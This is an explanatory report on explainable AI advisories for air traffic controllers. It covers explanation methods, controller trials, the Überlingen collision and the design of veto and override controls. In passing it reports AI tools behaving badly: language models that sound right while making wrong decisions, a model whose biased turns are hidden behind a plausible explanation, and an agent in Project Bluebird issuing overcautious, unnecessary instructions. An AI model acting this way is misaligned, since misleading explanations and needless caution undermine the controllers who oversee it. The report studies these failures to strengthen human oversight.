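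Their method is also biased by definition, because it considers only the terms on which the chosen manoeuvre does better and so can never report an advantage of the foil. If left 10 takes B close to a storm and right 15 doesn't, the explanation will still give the smaller turn as the reason for left 10. A purchaser can ask for the strongest point on each side, which adds a few words and gives the controller a reason that could count against the advice.

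### Charts of what influenced the model

Feature-attribution charts show how much each input raised or lowered the model's score for an action. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings. It adds the inputs in every possible order and averages the change each one makes to the score.

Suppose the score for "left 10" is 0.3 when the model has neither aircraft's position, 0.5 with only A's, 0.4 with only B's, and 0.9 with both. The contributions are

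A: ½[(0.5 − 0.3) + (0.9 − 0.4)] = 0.35

B: ½[(0.4 − 0.3) + (0.9 − 0.5)] = 0.25

and together they account for the rise from 0.3 to 0.9. The arithmetic is sound, but a conflict is a relation between two aircraft, and the chart has cut it into a separate bar for each. "A's position 0.35, B's position 0.25" tells a controller nothing about whether the turn is safe. C has no bar at all, since an input the model never received can't have one. To "remove" a position, the method also has to put something in its place, and the result may be traffic that could never occur.

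LIME, another common method, makes many small random changes to the inputs, records how the model responds, and fits a simple formula to the results close to the present case. A different set of random changes can produce a different explanation for the same case. The formula also works poorly where a small change in the traffic flips the advice, which is where a controller would most want an explanation.

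In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) mention both methods and try a third, the saliency map. They trained a model to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone by turning left, turning right or carrying on. The model predicts the total future reward for each action, and a bar chart shows how sensitive the highest prediction is to each of the six inputs. Near the zone, the zone's coordinates had the tallest bars. Later, the distance to the target did. The researchers interpreted this as a shift in the model's priority from safety to reaching the target.

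The chart doesn't establish that reading. The bars show what affects the score of the best action, not what makes it better than the others. Suppose being a mile closer to the target raises the score for turning left from 50 to 60 and the score for turning right from 40 to 50. Distance gets a tall bar, but turning left scores 10 points more at either distance. In the set-up they describe, the no-fly zone is also always in the middle of the grid. If it never moved in training, the model couldn't learn what a different position would mean, so a tall bar for the zone's coordinates is hard to interpret.

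These charts can still be useful in development. If the bar for "northbound" is taller than the bar for the other aircraft's position across thousands of cases, an engineer has a good clue to the left-turn habit. It is less clear how a controller could use such a chart in six seconds.

### Confidence figures and generated text

A confidence display is quick to read, and it shows how often similar advice is right if someone has checked the figure against results. Raw model scores often fail that check. The figure may also measure the wrong thing. A model trained on controllers' past decisions can report high confidence in a left turn because controllers would probably have chosen it, which doesn't establish that the turn is safe.

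A confidence figure that is accurate overall can hide the cases that matter. For example, if 98% of 900 advisories for level aircraft are right and 68% of 100 advisories for climbing aircraft are right, then 950 of the 1,000 are right. A display that always shows "95%" would be correct on average but much too high for climbing aircraft. And if C is missing from the data, the model has no information that would lower its confidence.

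Generated text has the opposite problem because it can answer any question. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine language models as controllers in simulated exchanges and found that they often sounded right while making wrong decisions. Giving them a worked transcript made eight of the nine sound more like a human controller but didn't improve the scores an automated judge gave them. The models were issuing instructions, not explaining them, but explanations can have the same problem. A language model given the words "B left 10" and asked for a reason will probably write something sensible about passing behind A, even if the system recommended the turn for a different reason.

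*Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) lists invented content, sensitivity to the wording of the request and slow responses among the recurring problems in this field. It also describes a more cautious design, in which the language model can only filter or rank solutions from a conventional solver. Explanations can follow the same principle. Venditti and colleagues' runway assistant writes its text by fixed rules, and the ship system fills in templates with figures from the planner, which makes the text dull but prevents it from mentioning an invented aircraft.

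### Plausible accounts and built-in reasons

Many of these techniques explain a model's choice after the model has made it, and such an explanation can fit every case anyone has looked at and still be false. For example, the model that turns northbound aircraft left learned to do so because of the old military area. An analyst who studies its advice for traffic like A and B could conclude that it sends the second aircraft behind the first, because a left turn has that effect whenever the other aircraft comes from the west.

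Reversing the picture separates the two accounts. If A comes from the east instead, passing behind it means turning right, and right 10 now gives the 6.5 miles. A model that chooses turns that pass behind will advise right 10. A model with a left-turn bias will advise left 15, which passes ahead with 6.2 miles. Both turns are safe, so a separation check would not flag the biased model, even though "passes behind A" was never a valid explanation of its advice. This matters when the bias leads to an unsafe turn, because controllers will have learned to expect the model to pass behind.

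In some systems, the reason for a recommendation is part of the design, so it does not need to be reconstructed. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, Mallard. It works in airspace where aircraft follow fixed GPS-guided lanes, and it simulates every solution before accepting it.

Mallard first predicts the next hour of traffic, including variations such as wind, slow pilots and 15 minutes without radio contact. It then classifies the earliest conflict by whether the aircraft are climbing, level or descending, by the angle between them and by their relative speed. Each of the 36 classes has a ranked list of solutions based on controllers' expertise. Mallard tries the first solution, changes only the part of the plan that caused the conflict, and simulates the whole sector again. If the change creates a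 new conflict, Mallard tries to resolve that too, up to a depth of three. If that fails, it goes back and tries the next solution. It accepts the first plan that keeps all the aircraft apart. If it finds none, it sends both aircraft to unoccupied levels and alerts the controller.

Mallard would not recommend "left 10", because it moves aircraft between lanes and levels. For A and B, its record might show that it tried sending B down, found another aircraft in the way, and then sent B up. That record would give a true answer to "why not descend?", because the program tried the descent and rejected it. A neural network that maps positions to turns has no such record.

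The explanation can still be uninformative. Mallard stops at the first safe plan it finds, so the full reason for a climb may be that climbing came next on its list. It offers no manoeuvre outside its library, and it hands over to people or other tools when severe weather breaks up the lanes. Bad input data would feed into its decisions, and the explanation would still be valid. UK controllers who walked through examples found the logic broadly familiar, but the agent has had only early tests on simplified traffic. To avoid overloading controllers, the proposed display for live use leaves out most of the reasoning unless they request it.

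Zou and colleagues also built their planner so that anyone can inspect its search step by step, but they did not test whether controllers understood it.

Reinforcement learning can partly build reasons into the model. Zou and colleagues point to work by Herman that splits the reward into meaningful parts, so that a model might predict separation, delay and the number of instructions separately. If the sum of these predictions selects the action, displaying the parts shows which of them decided the choice, which a saliency map does not. A controller could see that left 10 scored better than right 15 on delay and the same on separation. But each part is still a learned prediction, and the display gives no evidence that the separation figure is right, so the controller would still need the miss distance to check it.

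### Advice that matches the controller's own plan

Strategic conformance can avoid much of this trouble. The system proposes what the controller would have done anyway, so there is little to explain. Westin, Borst and colleagues built such advice in the European project MAHALO, described in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*. Controllers first solved 36 simulated conflicts by hand. The researchers then prepared personal advice that matched each controller's habits, group advice that matched their colleagues' habits, and optimised advice based on neither.

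Controllers' habits were hard to copy. A few controllers solved the same conflict in the same way every time, but most varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much. The researchers had too little data to train a reliable model for each person, so they had to construct the personal advice from whatever patterns they could find. Matching advice to a controller's habits may also not be enough to get it accepted. Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated why controllers sometimes rejected their own earlier solutions when they believed a machine had produced them, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

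The bigger problem is that advice copying the controller's decisions cannot correct the controller's mistakes. Suppose a controller overlooks a hazard in 20 of every 1,000 conflicts. A second adviser with the same error rate but independent mistakes would share about 0.4 of those 20 errors and could help prevent the rest, while a perfect copy would share all 20. If the controller tends not to look west before turning northbound traffic left, the copy will propose the left turn even when C is there, and the controller will feel that a second opinion has confirmed it.

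The sensible compromise is to match the controller's preferences on matters of taste and keep the hazard checks independent. Westin and colleagues suggest the separation margin as the most promising thing to personalise. A controller who likes at least 8 miles between aircraft would get "left 15", which gives 9.0 miles, and one content with 6 would get "left 10". The system would test both turns against all the traffic in its data.

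A model of the controller's habits could also be used to predict which alternative the controller had in mind, so that a contrastive explanation can address it. Westin and colleagues propose, as a next step, that systems explain why their solution is better than the one the operator prefers. If C is in the data, such a system could predict that this controller would turn B left 10, advise right 15 instead, and add "left 10 conflicts with C".

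## What trials with air traffic controllers found

Most of the evidence on how controllers respond to machine advice and its explanations comes from four European projects: MUFASA, MAHALO, ARTIMATION and TAPAS. All four received funding through SESAR, a public-private partnership to modernise European air traffic management. Project Bluebird, a British partnership between the air navigation provider NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, has added some recent observations.

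The last column of the table matters most for judging over-reliance, because a trial must include some wrong advice to test whether controllers catch it.

| Trial | Participants | What differed between runs | What the researchers recorded | Wrong advice or failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUFASA | 16 controllers, Ireland | Own or colleague's solution; amount of traffic | Acceptance, agreement, response time | None |
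| MUFASA follow-up | 14 controllers, Sweden, nine of them trainees | Own or colleague's solution; supposed source of the advice, or display | The same, plus questionnaires | None |
| MAHALO | 34 controllers, Italy and Sweden | Three kinds of advice, three displays | Changes to the advice, agreement, understanding, workload, response time | None |
| ARTIMATION | 11 experts and 10 students | Three displays | Ratings, interviews, brain activity | None |
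| TAPAS | Spanish operational staff | Task and level of automation | Observation, questionnaires, interviews | Malfunctions in some runs |
| Bluebird | Controllers watching two software agents | Type of agent | Spoken comments | The agents' own mistakes |

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The MUFASA researchers wanted to know whether controllers would accept advice from a machine that solved conflicts exactly as they did. No such machine existed, so the researchers simulated one. *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) describes how 16 controllers from Shannon first resolved simulated conflicts by hand. A few weeks later they saw the same conflicts again, with the map rotated and the route points renamed, and each came with a solution supposedly proposed by an automatic tool. Half of these solutions were the controller's own earlier ones. The other half were different but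 workable solutions from colleagues. The controllers said afterwards that they had not recognised their own.

Controllers accepted 75.0% of their own solutions and 56.6% of their colleagues'. They responded to their own in 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 5.9 seconds for their colleagues'. So strategic conformance helped, but controllers still rejected 64 of the 256 advisories that copied their own solutions. TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* gives the number rejected as 61.

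The researchers told the controllers that every advisory would solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. Every rejection was therefore under-reliance, but probably harmless.

Acceptance was also higher in the heavy-traffic scenarios (74.6%) than in the light-traffic ones (57.0%). Westin suggests that controllers short of time may not have evaluated the advice fully, which would be worrying in a control room. But the heavy and light scenarios also contained different conflicts, and the advice may have suited those in the heavy scenarios better. The scenarios were also artificial. Each lasted two minutes, traffic moved at four times its real speed, and controllers could not change an aircraft's level.

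Controllers might have rejected the advice because they solved the same conflict differently on different days, because they distrusted machines, or because the display didn't make the advice clear enough. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tested all three explanations with 14 Swedish controllers in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

Inconsistency looks like the best explanation, although how consistent controllers appear depends on how one describes a solution. Each controller solved the same disguised conflict four times. Seven consistently turned an aircraft to pass behind the other, and four consistently turned one to pass in front, but only three consistently chose the same aircraft and turned it right. In the running example, a controller in the habit of passing behind might turn B left one day and A right the next. A tool that replayed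 the first solution on the second day would recommend turning B when the controller would turn A, even though both turns follow the same habit.

To test for distrust of machines, the researchers told five experienced controllers that some advisories came from a colleague and others from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, so acceptance could hardly differ between the two sources. In questionnaires, they rated the solutions attributed to a colleague as slightly safer, although the two sets were identical. Some also reported accepting advisories they disagreed with, and one explained that there was "no reason to distrust them". A controller who accepts an advisory may therefore think it is right, or may just see no reason to object.

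The nine trainees tried two versions of the solution space diagram. They reported that the fuller version made it much easier to understand the reasons for an advisory, but they accepted the same number of advisories with each version, 26 of 36 in all. Thirty-six decisions are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result is a reason for caution about using reported understanding to predict what controllers will do.

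### Personalised advice and three amounts of explanation

The MAHALO researchers asked whether a system should match the controller's habits or explain its advice. Westin and colleagues tested both ideas together, using the personal, group and optimised advice described earlier. Each kind of advice appeared with three displays. The first showed the advised heading as a line, the second added a solution space diagram, and the third also added text that included the system's target separation. Controllers could accept the heading, adjust it, reverse the direction of the turn or change the aircraft's level. Only the Swedish controllers could reject the advice and move the other aircraft.

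The researchers analysed data from 32 of the 34 controllers. They analysed the two countries separately because the advice and the interface differed between them. The trials used two traffic scenarios in each country.

Controllers' agreement varied with the kind of advice, but they did not always agree most with personal advice. They agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario and least with it in one Swedish scenario. In the Italian scenario, after any changes the controllers made, the separation differed from the optimised target by 0.54 miles on average, compared with 1.62 miles for personal advice.

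The "optimised" advice differed between the two countries. The Italian version aimed for a separation of about 7 miles and appeared 20 seconds into the scenario. The Swedish version aimed for about 10.5 miles and appeared more than a minute later, so controllers may have found the separation excessive and the advice late. The personal advice was based on only six examples of how each controller solved each type of conflict.

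The amount of explanation had no significant main effect on agreement, workload, response time or the final separation between aircraft. The result for acceptance is less clear because Westin and colleagues compared all nine combinations of advice and display in a single test. A significant result means that some of the combinations differed, but it doesn't separate the effect of the display from the effect of the advice.

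The one significant interaction was in the second Italian scenario, where more explanation raised agreement with group advice and lowered agreement with personal and optimised advice (*p* = 0.011). It would be unwise to base a design on this result, because the researchers could test for such an interaction on four measures in each of four scenarios. If explanations had no effect and the 16 tests were independent, at least one would still give a result this strong about 16% of the time.

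The researchers found a more useful pattern when they divided controllers by the separation they usually preferred. Controllers whose preference was close to the optimised target generally responded as well or better with more explanation. Those whose preference was further away tended to respond worse and change the advice more. In the second Italian scenario, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the first group left the separation unchanged, while the typical controller in the second changed it by 2.57 miles. Of the 84 possible comparisons of this kind (seven measures, three displays and four scenarios), 11 were significant, compared with about four expected by chance.

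This suggests that the explanations were useful. Controllers who knew the system's target separation could tell that they wanted a different one and change it. But changing 7.7 miles to 10 is a matter of preference, since both are safe.

In CORDIS's *Modern ATM via Human/Automation Learning Optimisation*, the MAHALO team argues that when a system gives poor advice, a good explanation should make controllers less willing to accept it. The team presents this as a thought experiment, and the trial did not test it.

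### Why experts preferred the plain display

Hurter and colleagues ran the ARTIMATION trial with 11 experts, mostly instructors and former controllers, and 10 students near the end of their training. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic leading up to a conflict and then studied a proposed solution for 30 to 60 seconds. The solution appeared as a plain "black box" display, a heat map or a storyboard. Participants drew the solution they would use themselves and answered questions about the tool.

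All 11 experts preferred the black box. They found it clear and quick to read, and it resembled tools they already used. Participants complained that the heat map could hide important information on the radar display, and that the storyboard took so long to study that a controller might lose track of other traffic. Among the students, six would want to use the black box in future, three the heat map and one the storyboard.

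The explanations also didn't improve how well participants said they understood why the system had proposed a solution. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average rating for hard conflicts was 3.44 with each of the three displays, and for easy ones it was between 4.22 and 4.33. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

These averages probably cover only nine participants. Nearly all the figures in the published tables are multiples of one-ninth, such as 3.44 (31/9), and averaging 21 people's answers would not produce them. The experts' preference for the black box comes from the interviews, so it doesn't depend on these figures.

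Brain recordings gave different results. An index meant to measure people's immediate attraction to what they see was highest for the storyboard among experts and for the heat map among students, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Hurter and colleagues suggest that the experts' stated preference may partly reflect familiarity. A longer trial might have changed some participants' minds, but they already had unusually generous conditions, with one conflict at a time and up to a minute to study it.

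Even the black box showed the minimum distance between the aircraft, so the trial supports showing controllers the advice and the resulting separation with little else on the screen. It is weaker evidence for showing the advice alone.

When the proposal differed from their own solution, experts tended to compare the two and start from the assumption that their own was better. Students gave the two equal weight and were the group that most often said a different proposal made them doubt their own plan. This doubt could help a student who has overlooked something, but it could also lead one to abandon a good plan for a bad one. Since participants drew a solution only after seeing the advice, the trial could not measure how often either happened.

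ARTIMATION also tested feature-attribution charts on a second task, predicting take-off delays. According to Fennedy and colleagues, the charts used SHAP, LIME and DALEX, with red bars for factors that lengthened the predicted delay and green bars for those that shortened it. Controllers preferred DALEX but criticised all three because the charts did not show why the selected factors mattered operationally. For example, a controller cannot check or act on a bar showing that the time of day adds four minutes.

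Researchers from MAHALO and ARTIMATION later wrote joint recommendations, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023). They advise considering transparency for tasks without tight time limits. For urgent conflicts, they think showing the separation that the advice would produce is enough.

### Explanations for planners and for controllers

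The TAPAS researchers compared a task that leaves time to read explanations with one that does not. *Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain* (Valle, Lema and colleagues) describes a three-day simulation of each task with staff from ENAIRE, Spain's air navigation service provider.

In the first trial, flow managers planned traffic for the following day. The system looked for sectors where demand would exceed 110% of capacity and proposed delays or lower cruising levels for particular flights. A flow manager could open the explanation for a single flight and follow it through a decision tree.

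The flow managers considered the explanations appropriate but sometimes hard to access, and the tool gave them far more detail than they wanted. They expected to use the step-by-step calculations in training or certification, not at work. They asked to see the effect on each sector instead of each flight, and totals such as the delay saved. They also had to accept or reject the whole plan, so if an explanation revealed a problem in one sector, they could not remove that part and keep the rest.

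The simulation did not test whether the explanations were valid. The decision tree came from a second model trained to imitate the first, so a flow manager could read a clear tree that differed from what the original model had done.

The flow managers did not think they would need many explanations even if the system made more of the decisions. They said they already trust CASA, the EUROCONTROL algorithm that allocates delays, without seeing how it works, because it solves the problem. José Manuel Cordero, who coordinated TAPAS, says in CORDIS's *Explainable AI for increased trust in air traffic management software* that beyond a certain point, explanations become too complex to add anything and users have to trust the underlying logic. That may be acceptable for tomorrow's delays, which people can still correct in the morning, but it is harder to accept for a turn that a controller has to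 order within 90 seconds.

The second simulation covered conflicts in two high-altitude sectors controlled from Madrid. The designers showed controllers facts about the conflict and a ranked list of actions, but left out explanations of the model's reasoning. Controllers found this enough. By default, they wanted to see only the aircraft involved, the time to the conflict, the distance at the closest point of approach, the best solution, and when the aircraft could return to its route. They preferred to see other solutions only on request. They also found the tool much more useful after the researchers moved it from a second screen to the radar display.

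These controllers tended to accept a solution that resolved the conflict even when they disagreed with it, much like the experienced controllers in Sweden. Valle and colleagues conclude that users need trust in the system more than they need explanations, and that this trust develops through use. Seeing a solution's effect before deciding seemed to help more than an explanation of it, which fits the case for showing safety evidence. The conclusion about trust is more troubling, because long experience of correct advice also leads to complacency.

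In some TAPAS runs, the system carried out its own solutions while controllers monitored it, and the researchers tested what happened when it malfunctioned. The controllers noticed every malfunction and resolved the remaining conflicts themselves. Valle and colleagues had expected this from well-trained people and worried more about controllers who had spent years only monitoring.

A perfect score means little without the number of malfunctions, which was not reported. If controllers caught 10 out of 10, the true miss rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level, compared with about 3% if they caught 100 out of 100. The kind of malfunction matters too, since a tool that stops responding is much easier to notice than one that proposes a sensible-looking turn towards aircraft C.

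### Watching an agent make mistakes

In Project Bluebird's sessions, Procter and colleagues asked controllers to think aloud while they watched the agents Hawk and Falcon control simulated traffic. The controllers saw errors that nobody had planned. The marks on relevant aircraft helped them diagnose Hawk's excessive caution.

The controllers also became more critical as they watched. One described growing more negative about an agent that repeatedly failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues conclude that controllers can distrust an agent that is safe and easy to understand if its work falls short of their professional standards. Explanations don't always increase trust, and here they helped controllers find good reasons to trust an agent less.

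Mistakes were easier to find in these sessions because the controllers had no traffic of their own to handle and the researchers had invited them to comment. The errors they discussed were mostly excessive caution and unnecessary instructions, which are not the errors that cause collisions. The findings are preliminary, and Procter and colleagues do not say how many controllers took part.

TRUSTY, a European project on remote towers, from which controllers manage an airport using camera images, also studies trust. ENAC's *Final Validation Experiment of the TRUSTY Project* (2025) describes the aim as understanding how controllers interact with explainable AI and come to trust it. The final trial took place in ENAC's simulator in March 2025. JARVIS, another recent European project, has developed an assistant for resolving conflicts, which is closer to the advisory on aircraft B.

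### What acceptance leaves out

Acceptance, preference and trust are easier to measure than the ability to catch wrong advice, and they can be high when that ability is low. In MUFASA, a tool that persuaded controllers to accept every recommendation unread would have scored 100% acceptance. That tool would be dangerous if it proposed a wrong turn, because controllers would accept it without checking. Of the trials described here, only the TAPAS malfunction runs tested whether controllers would step in when a system failed, and those runs did not compare different explanations.

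The researchers can reasonably say in their defence that these were early usability studies. There is little point in testing whether a storyboard helps controllers catch errors if they can't read it in time. Wrong advice can also spoil a comparison between displays, because people lose trust quickly after a failure and may remain suspicious in the next run.

But some of the projects' conclusions go beyond usability. Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues (2023) write in *Learning for Air Traffic Management* that transparency "is not required" as long as the system is doing the right thing. That may well be true, but a controller cannot know in advance whether the system is right, and a trial that includes only workable advice cannot show what happens when the system is wrong.

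The same guidelines make a better case for explanations, proposing that they are most valuable when the controller disagrees with the system and does not understand why. If so, averaging over all advisories would hide most of the benefit. Suppose controllers disagree with a quarter of the advisories, and an explanation changes their decision in a fifth of those cases. Overall acceptance would then change by only 5 percentage points. In a trial with 256 advisories for each display and acceptance of around 75%, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The lack of a main effect in MAHALO is therefore compatible with explanations mattering a good deal in these disagreements.

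However, this defence does not cover controllers who agree with a wrong advisory and so have no reason to look at the explanation. It also depends on controllers acting on their disagreements, but in both Sweden and Spain some accepted advice they disagreed with.

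## Make challenge and override workable

Suppose the display marks every aircraft the AI included in its calculation. Aircraft C has no mark, and the controller realises that the recommendation "turn B left 10 degrees" would send B towards C. The controller still has to stop that turn and put B on a different course, which takes time, the authority to refuse, an alternative that still works and the skill to carry it out. If one of these is missing, the controller may understand the mistake but be unable to prevent it.

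### Count the seconds

A and B lose their 5-mile separation 282 seconds after the advisory appears and reach their closest point of approach at 306 seconds. B has to turn well before separation is lost for the gap to widen in time. The table covers the case where the controller rejects the advisory. Its durations are all assumptions, which a team should replace with times from its own control room.

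| Step | Assumed duration | Time since the advisory appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Finish another radio call and notice the advisory | 10 s | 10 s |
| Read the explanation | 6 s | 16 s |
| Look at the surrounding traffic and reject the advisory | 10 s | 26 s |
| Choose another solution | 20 s | 46 s |
| Give the instruction and hear the readback | 10 s | 56 s |
| Pilot sets the new course and the aircraft responds | 15 s | 71 s |

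Recordings from a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 give the last two figures some support. In the timeline in the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, a pilot reads back a short instruction after four seconds. One crew took about 14 seconds to reach the required rate of descent after an onboard system's command, although the system's designers had assumed five. These were emergency manoeuvres, so a routine turn could take longer.

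The controller's deadline for rejecting the advisory depends on how long the alternatives remain usable. If B turns right 20 degrees *t* minutes after the advisory appears, it will miss A by 8.68 − 1.965*t* miles, which drops below 5 miles after 112 seconds. Choosing the turn, giving the instruction and waiting for the aircraft to respond take 45 of those seconds, so the controller has to reject the advisory within 67 seconds. The same calculation gives the other deadlines below. The climb deadline assumes a climb rate of 1,000 feet a minute and a vertical separation minimum of 1,000 feet.

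| Alternative to "left 10" | B must start it within | Controller must reject the advisory within |
|---|---|---|
| Right 15 degrees | 47 s | 2 s |
| Right 20 degrees | 112 s | 67 s |
| Right 30 degrees | 177 s | 132 s |
| Climb 1,000 feet, if that level is free | 222 s | 177 s |

A 15-degree right turn, the smallest safe turn when the advisory appeared, is no longer safe by the time anyone could read the explanation. If the controller wants to turn B by no more than 20 degrees, the last chance to challenge the advisory comes almost four minutes before the closest point of approach. The controller in the first table has 41 seconds to spare, which two or three radio calls could use up. Sharper turns and climbs leave more time but need more empty airspace. A display that counts down only to the closest point of approach therefore makes the situation look much less urgent than it is. Showing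 how long the best alternative remains available would be more useful.

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) expects urgent decisions to depend mainly on what the display shows in real time. It cites an experiment by Mercado and colleagues in which correct rejections of bad advice rose by 12% when the display added the software agent's reasoning, and by a further 14% when it added the agent's uncertainty. This is encouraging because explanations increased acceptance of wrong advice in many other studies. However, the participants were managing unmanned vehicles and did not have pilots waiting for instructions by radio.

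### Decide what silence means

A system that acts on consent sends the turn only after the controller accepts it, whereas a system that acts unless vetoed sends it when a countdown ends without an objection. Both treat silence as a decision, refusal in the first case and approval in the second, even though the controller may simply have been busy on the telephone.

European law requires that people be able to override high-risk AI systems, but leaves this choice open. EASA's 2024 guidance accepts both arrangements at Level 2A, where the system must give feedback early enough for the user to double-check or veto its decisions. When procedures require someone to validate a decision, objective HF-04 adds a request for a cross-check, modelled on the "two man rule" already used in cockpits and control rooms.

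Veto looks better than consent when we use average rates. Suppose 10 of 10,000 advisories are wrong, and the controller fails to respond in time to 2% of all advisories, right or wrong. Under consent, about 200 conflicts get no turn, even though the advice was correct for nearly all of them. Under veto, a wrong turn goes through because the controller failed to respond only once in 50,000 advisories.

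That assumes people read as carefully under both arrangements. Under veto, agreeing takes no effort, so a controller who has stopped expecting errors can let everything through. If 60% of advisories pass unread, 6 of the 10 wrong turns go out. Under consent, a controller can also click "accept" without reading, but at least someone has to be at the screen.

If the controller does not respond under consent, A and B remain in a conflict the system has already flagged, and a colleague or a separate alert may still catch it. Under veto, B turns towards C, which is missing from the system's data, so the system will not warn anyone. This seems a good reason to require consent for turns and climbs and keep veto for steps that are easy to undo, such as a reminder to change radio frequency. If nobody answers an advisory, the system can alert a second controller while there is still time to act.

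If a provider chooses veto, the countdown has to be long enough for the controller to check the advisory properly. Under the assumptions above, the controller needs 26 seconds to find the problem, and the system has to send the left turn by about 74 seconds, leaving 15 for the aircraft to respond. With a 15-second countdown, only a controller who was already watching the advisory could veto it in time.

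### Settle who outranks whom

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft were flying at the same level towards the same point near Überlingen. Both carried TCAS, a collision avoidance system that coordinates with the one in the other aircraft to order one crew to climb and the other to descend. These orders are called "resolution advisories", which is confusing because pilots are supposed to obey them.

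*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by the German accident investigation bureau BFU, says that a controller in Zurich told a Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before it collided with a Boeing. Seven seconds after the controller's instruction, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's copilot said TCAS was telling them to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was "guiding us down". The Tupolev kept descending, and so did the Boeing, whose crew obeyed TCAS. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

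The Tupolev's crew had an explanation from the controller, who had mentioned crossing traffic, and a TCAS order that both pilots understood. They needed a rule for choosing between the controller and TCAS, and their manual gave air traffic control the highest priority. The Boeing's operator taught its pilots to follow TCAS. According to the FAA account, part of the disagreement came from the word "backup" in the manufacturer's guide, which pilots could take to mean that the controller's instructions came first. The controller could not resolve the contradiction either. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 23 seconds after it was ordered, but the controller was handling a third aircraft on another frequency and did not notice the message.

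In a similar case over Japan 17 months earlier, two airliners narrowly missed each other when one followed a controller's mistaken instruction and the other followed TCAS.

The International Civil Aviation Organization changed its procedures with effect from 27 November 2003. The present wording, in the UK CAA's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)*, requires pilots to follow an order from the aircraft's collision avoidance system immediately, even against a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre the opposite way. Once a pilot reports such an order, the controller may not try to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports "clear of conflict". The controller also stops being responsible for separating it from other aircraft affected by its manoeuvre.

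A written rule has not been enough to make pilots follow TCAS orders. Drozdowski and Michalski's *What's Going On Up There?* found that pilots followed only 38% of orders correctly in radar data covering nine million flight hours. *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal by the pilots' and controllers' federations, IFALPA and IFATCA, reports that pilots flew in the opposite direction in response to 34% of orders. By contrast, the 3,800 pilots surveyed in EUROCONTROL and IATA's *TCAS RA Not Followed* reported not following only 15% of orders, most often because they could see the other aircraft.

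A controller should check a recommendation such as "turn B left 10 degrees" against independent evidence, but a pilot should not do this with a TCAS order. Training and displays therefore have to make clear which outputs are proposals and which are commands.

Pilots also have reasons to obey TCAS that don't usually apply to a control-room advisory. TCAS acts about 35 seconds before a possible collision, coordinates the two aircraft, and works independently of the ground system that has just failed to separate them. None of these reasons applies to an AI tool that uses the controller's own radar feed and gives advice five minutes ahead, so Überlingen does not justify letting such a tool overrule the controller.

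Procedures should rank TCAS first, then the controller, then the advisory system. If the system sends turn instructions directly to aircraft, it should be explicitly banned from instructing an aircraft that is following a TCAS order, because the rule as written addresses only the controller. It also needs to receive notice of the order quickly. BFU recommended developing an automatic link to the ground for this purpose after a radio report failed to get through. Procedures should also cover disagreements on the ground, such as whether a supervisor may insist on an advisory that the controller has refused.

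### Accept, modify, reject, ask why, switch off

A controller who is allowed to reject a recommendation still needs an alternative action. The five controls in the heading cover most cases, and rejection needs the most thought.

EASA requires a system to process and act on a rejection (a corollary of HF-05) and to propose alternatives (HF-08). It wrote these teaming objectives mainly for Level 2B, but a buyer can apply them to a simpler tool. At the least, a rejected advisory should not reappear ten seconds later. If a proposed alternative cuts the time needed to choose another turn from 20 seconds to 8, the controller can reject "left 10" up to 79 seconds after it appears and still use "right 20".

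But the alternative comes from the same data, so with C missing, the next suggestion may well be "left 15". One solution, from EASA's guidance on HF-03, is to let users correct the system's picture of the situation. If the controller can mark traffic to the west with one click, the next suggestion has a chance of being right.

Some of EASA's other objectives could make overriding harder. Under HF-05, the system should identify a poor strategy and argue for a better one, and under HF-07 it should detect poor decisions in urgent situations and alert the user. The danger is real, since people under stress can fixate on one solution. But if the controller correctly turns B right to avoid C, a system without C's position will classify the turn as unnecessarily large and object. The controller then has to deal with the objection while B is flying towards the conflict. A specification could limit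 the system to one short objection that lists the aircraft it considered, and prevent it from repeating the objection unless the data change.

"Modify" lets the controller keep a recommendation but change its value, for example from left 10 to left 15, and see the new distances before the instruction goes out. A mistaken acceptance should be just as easy to correct. EASA expects slips, such as pressing the wrong button, to matter more as users approve more outputs. Its objective HF-29 suggests displaying or reading back an input before the system acts on it. A three-second "undo" would do this with less interruption than a confirmation box, which people soon learn to dismiss out of habit.

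Selecting "Ask why" must never count as accepting a recommendation. When the system will act unless the controller vetoes it in time, selecting "Ask why" should also stop the countdown, although the aircraft will keep moving while the controller reads the explanation.

Accepting and rejecting an advisory should be equally quick, with a sample of each discussed after the shift, including what the controller checked before accepting. Organisations often want to require a reason for every rejection so they can learn what is wrong with the tool. But if accepting takes one click and rejecting takes a click and an 8-second menu, the menu uses a fifth of the controller's 41 spare seconds. It also discourages rejection, because people correct a machine less often when correcting takes extra effort, and controllers would soon learn that rejecting an advisory brings questions. Out of 1,000 advisories,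 a manager might receive 50 reasons for rejections and nothing about the 950 acceptances, some of them for advisories nobody read.

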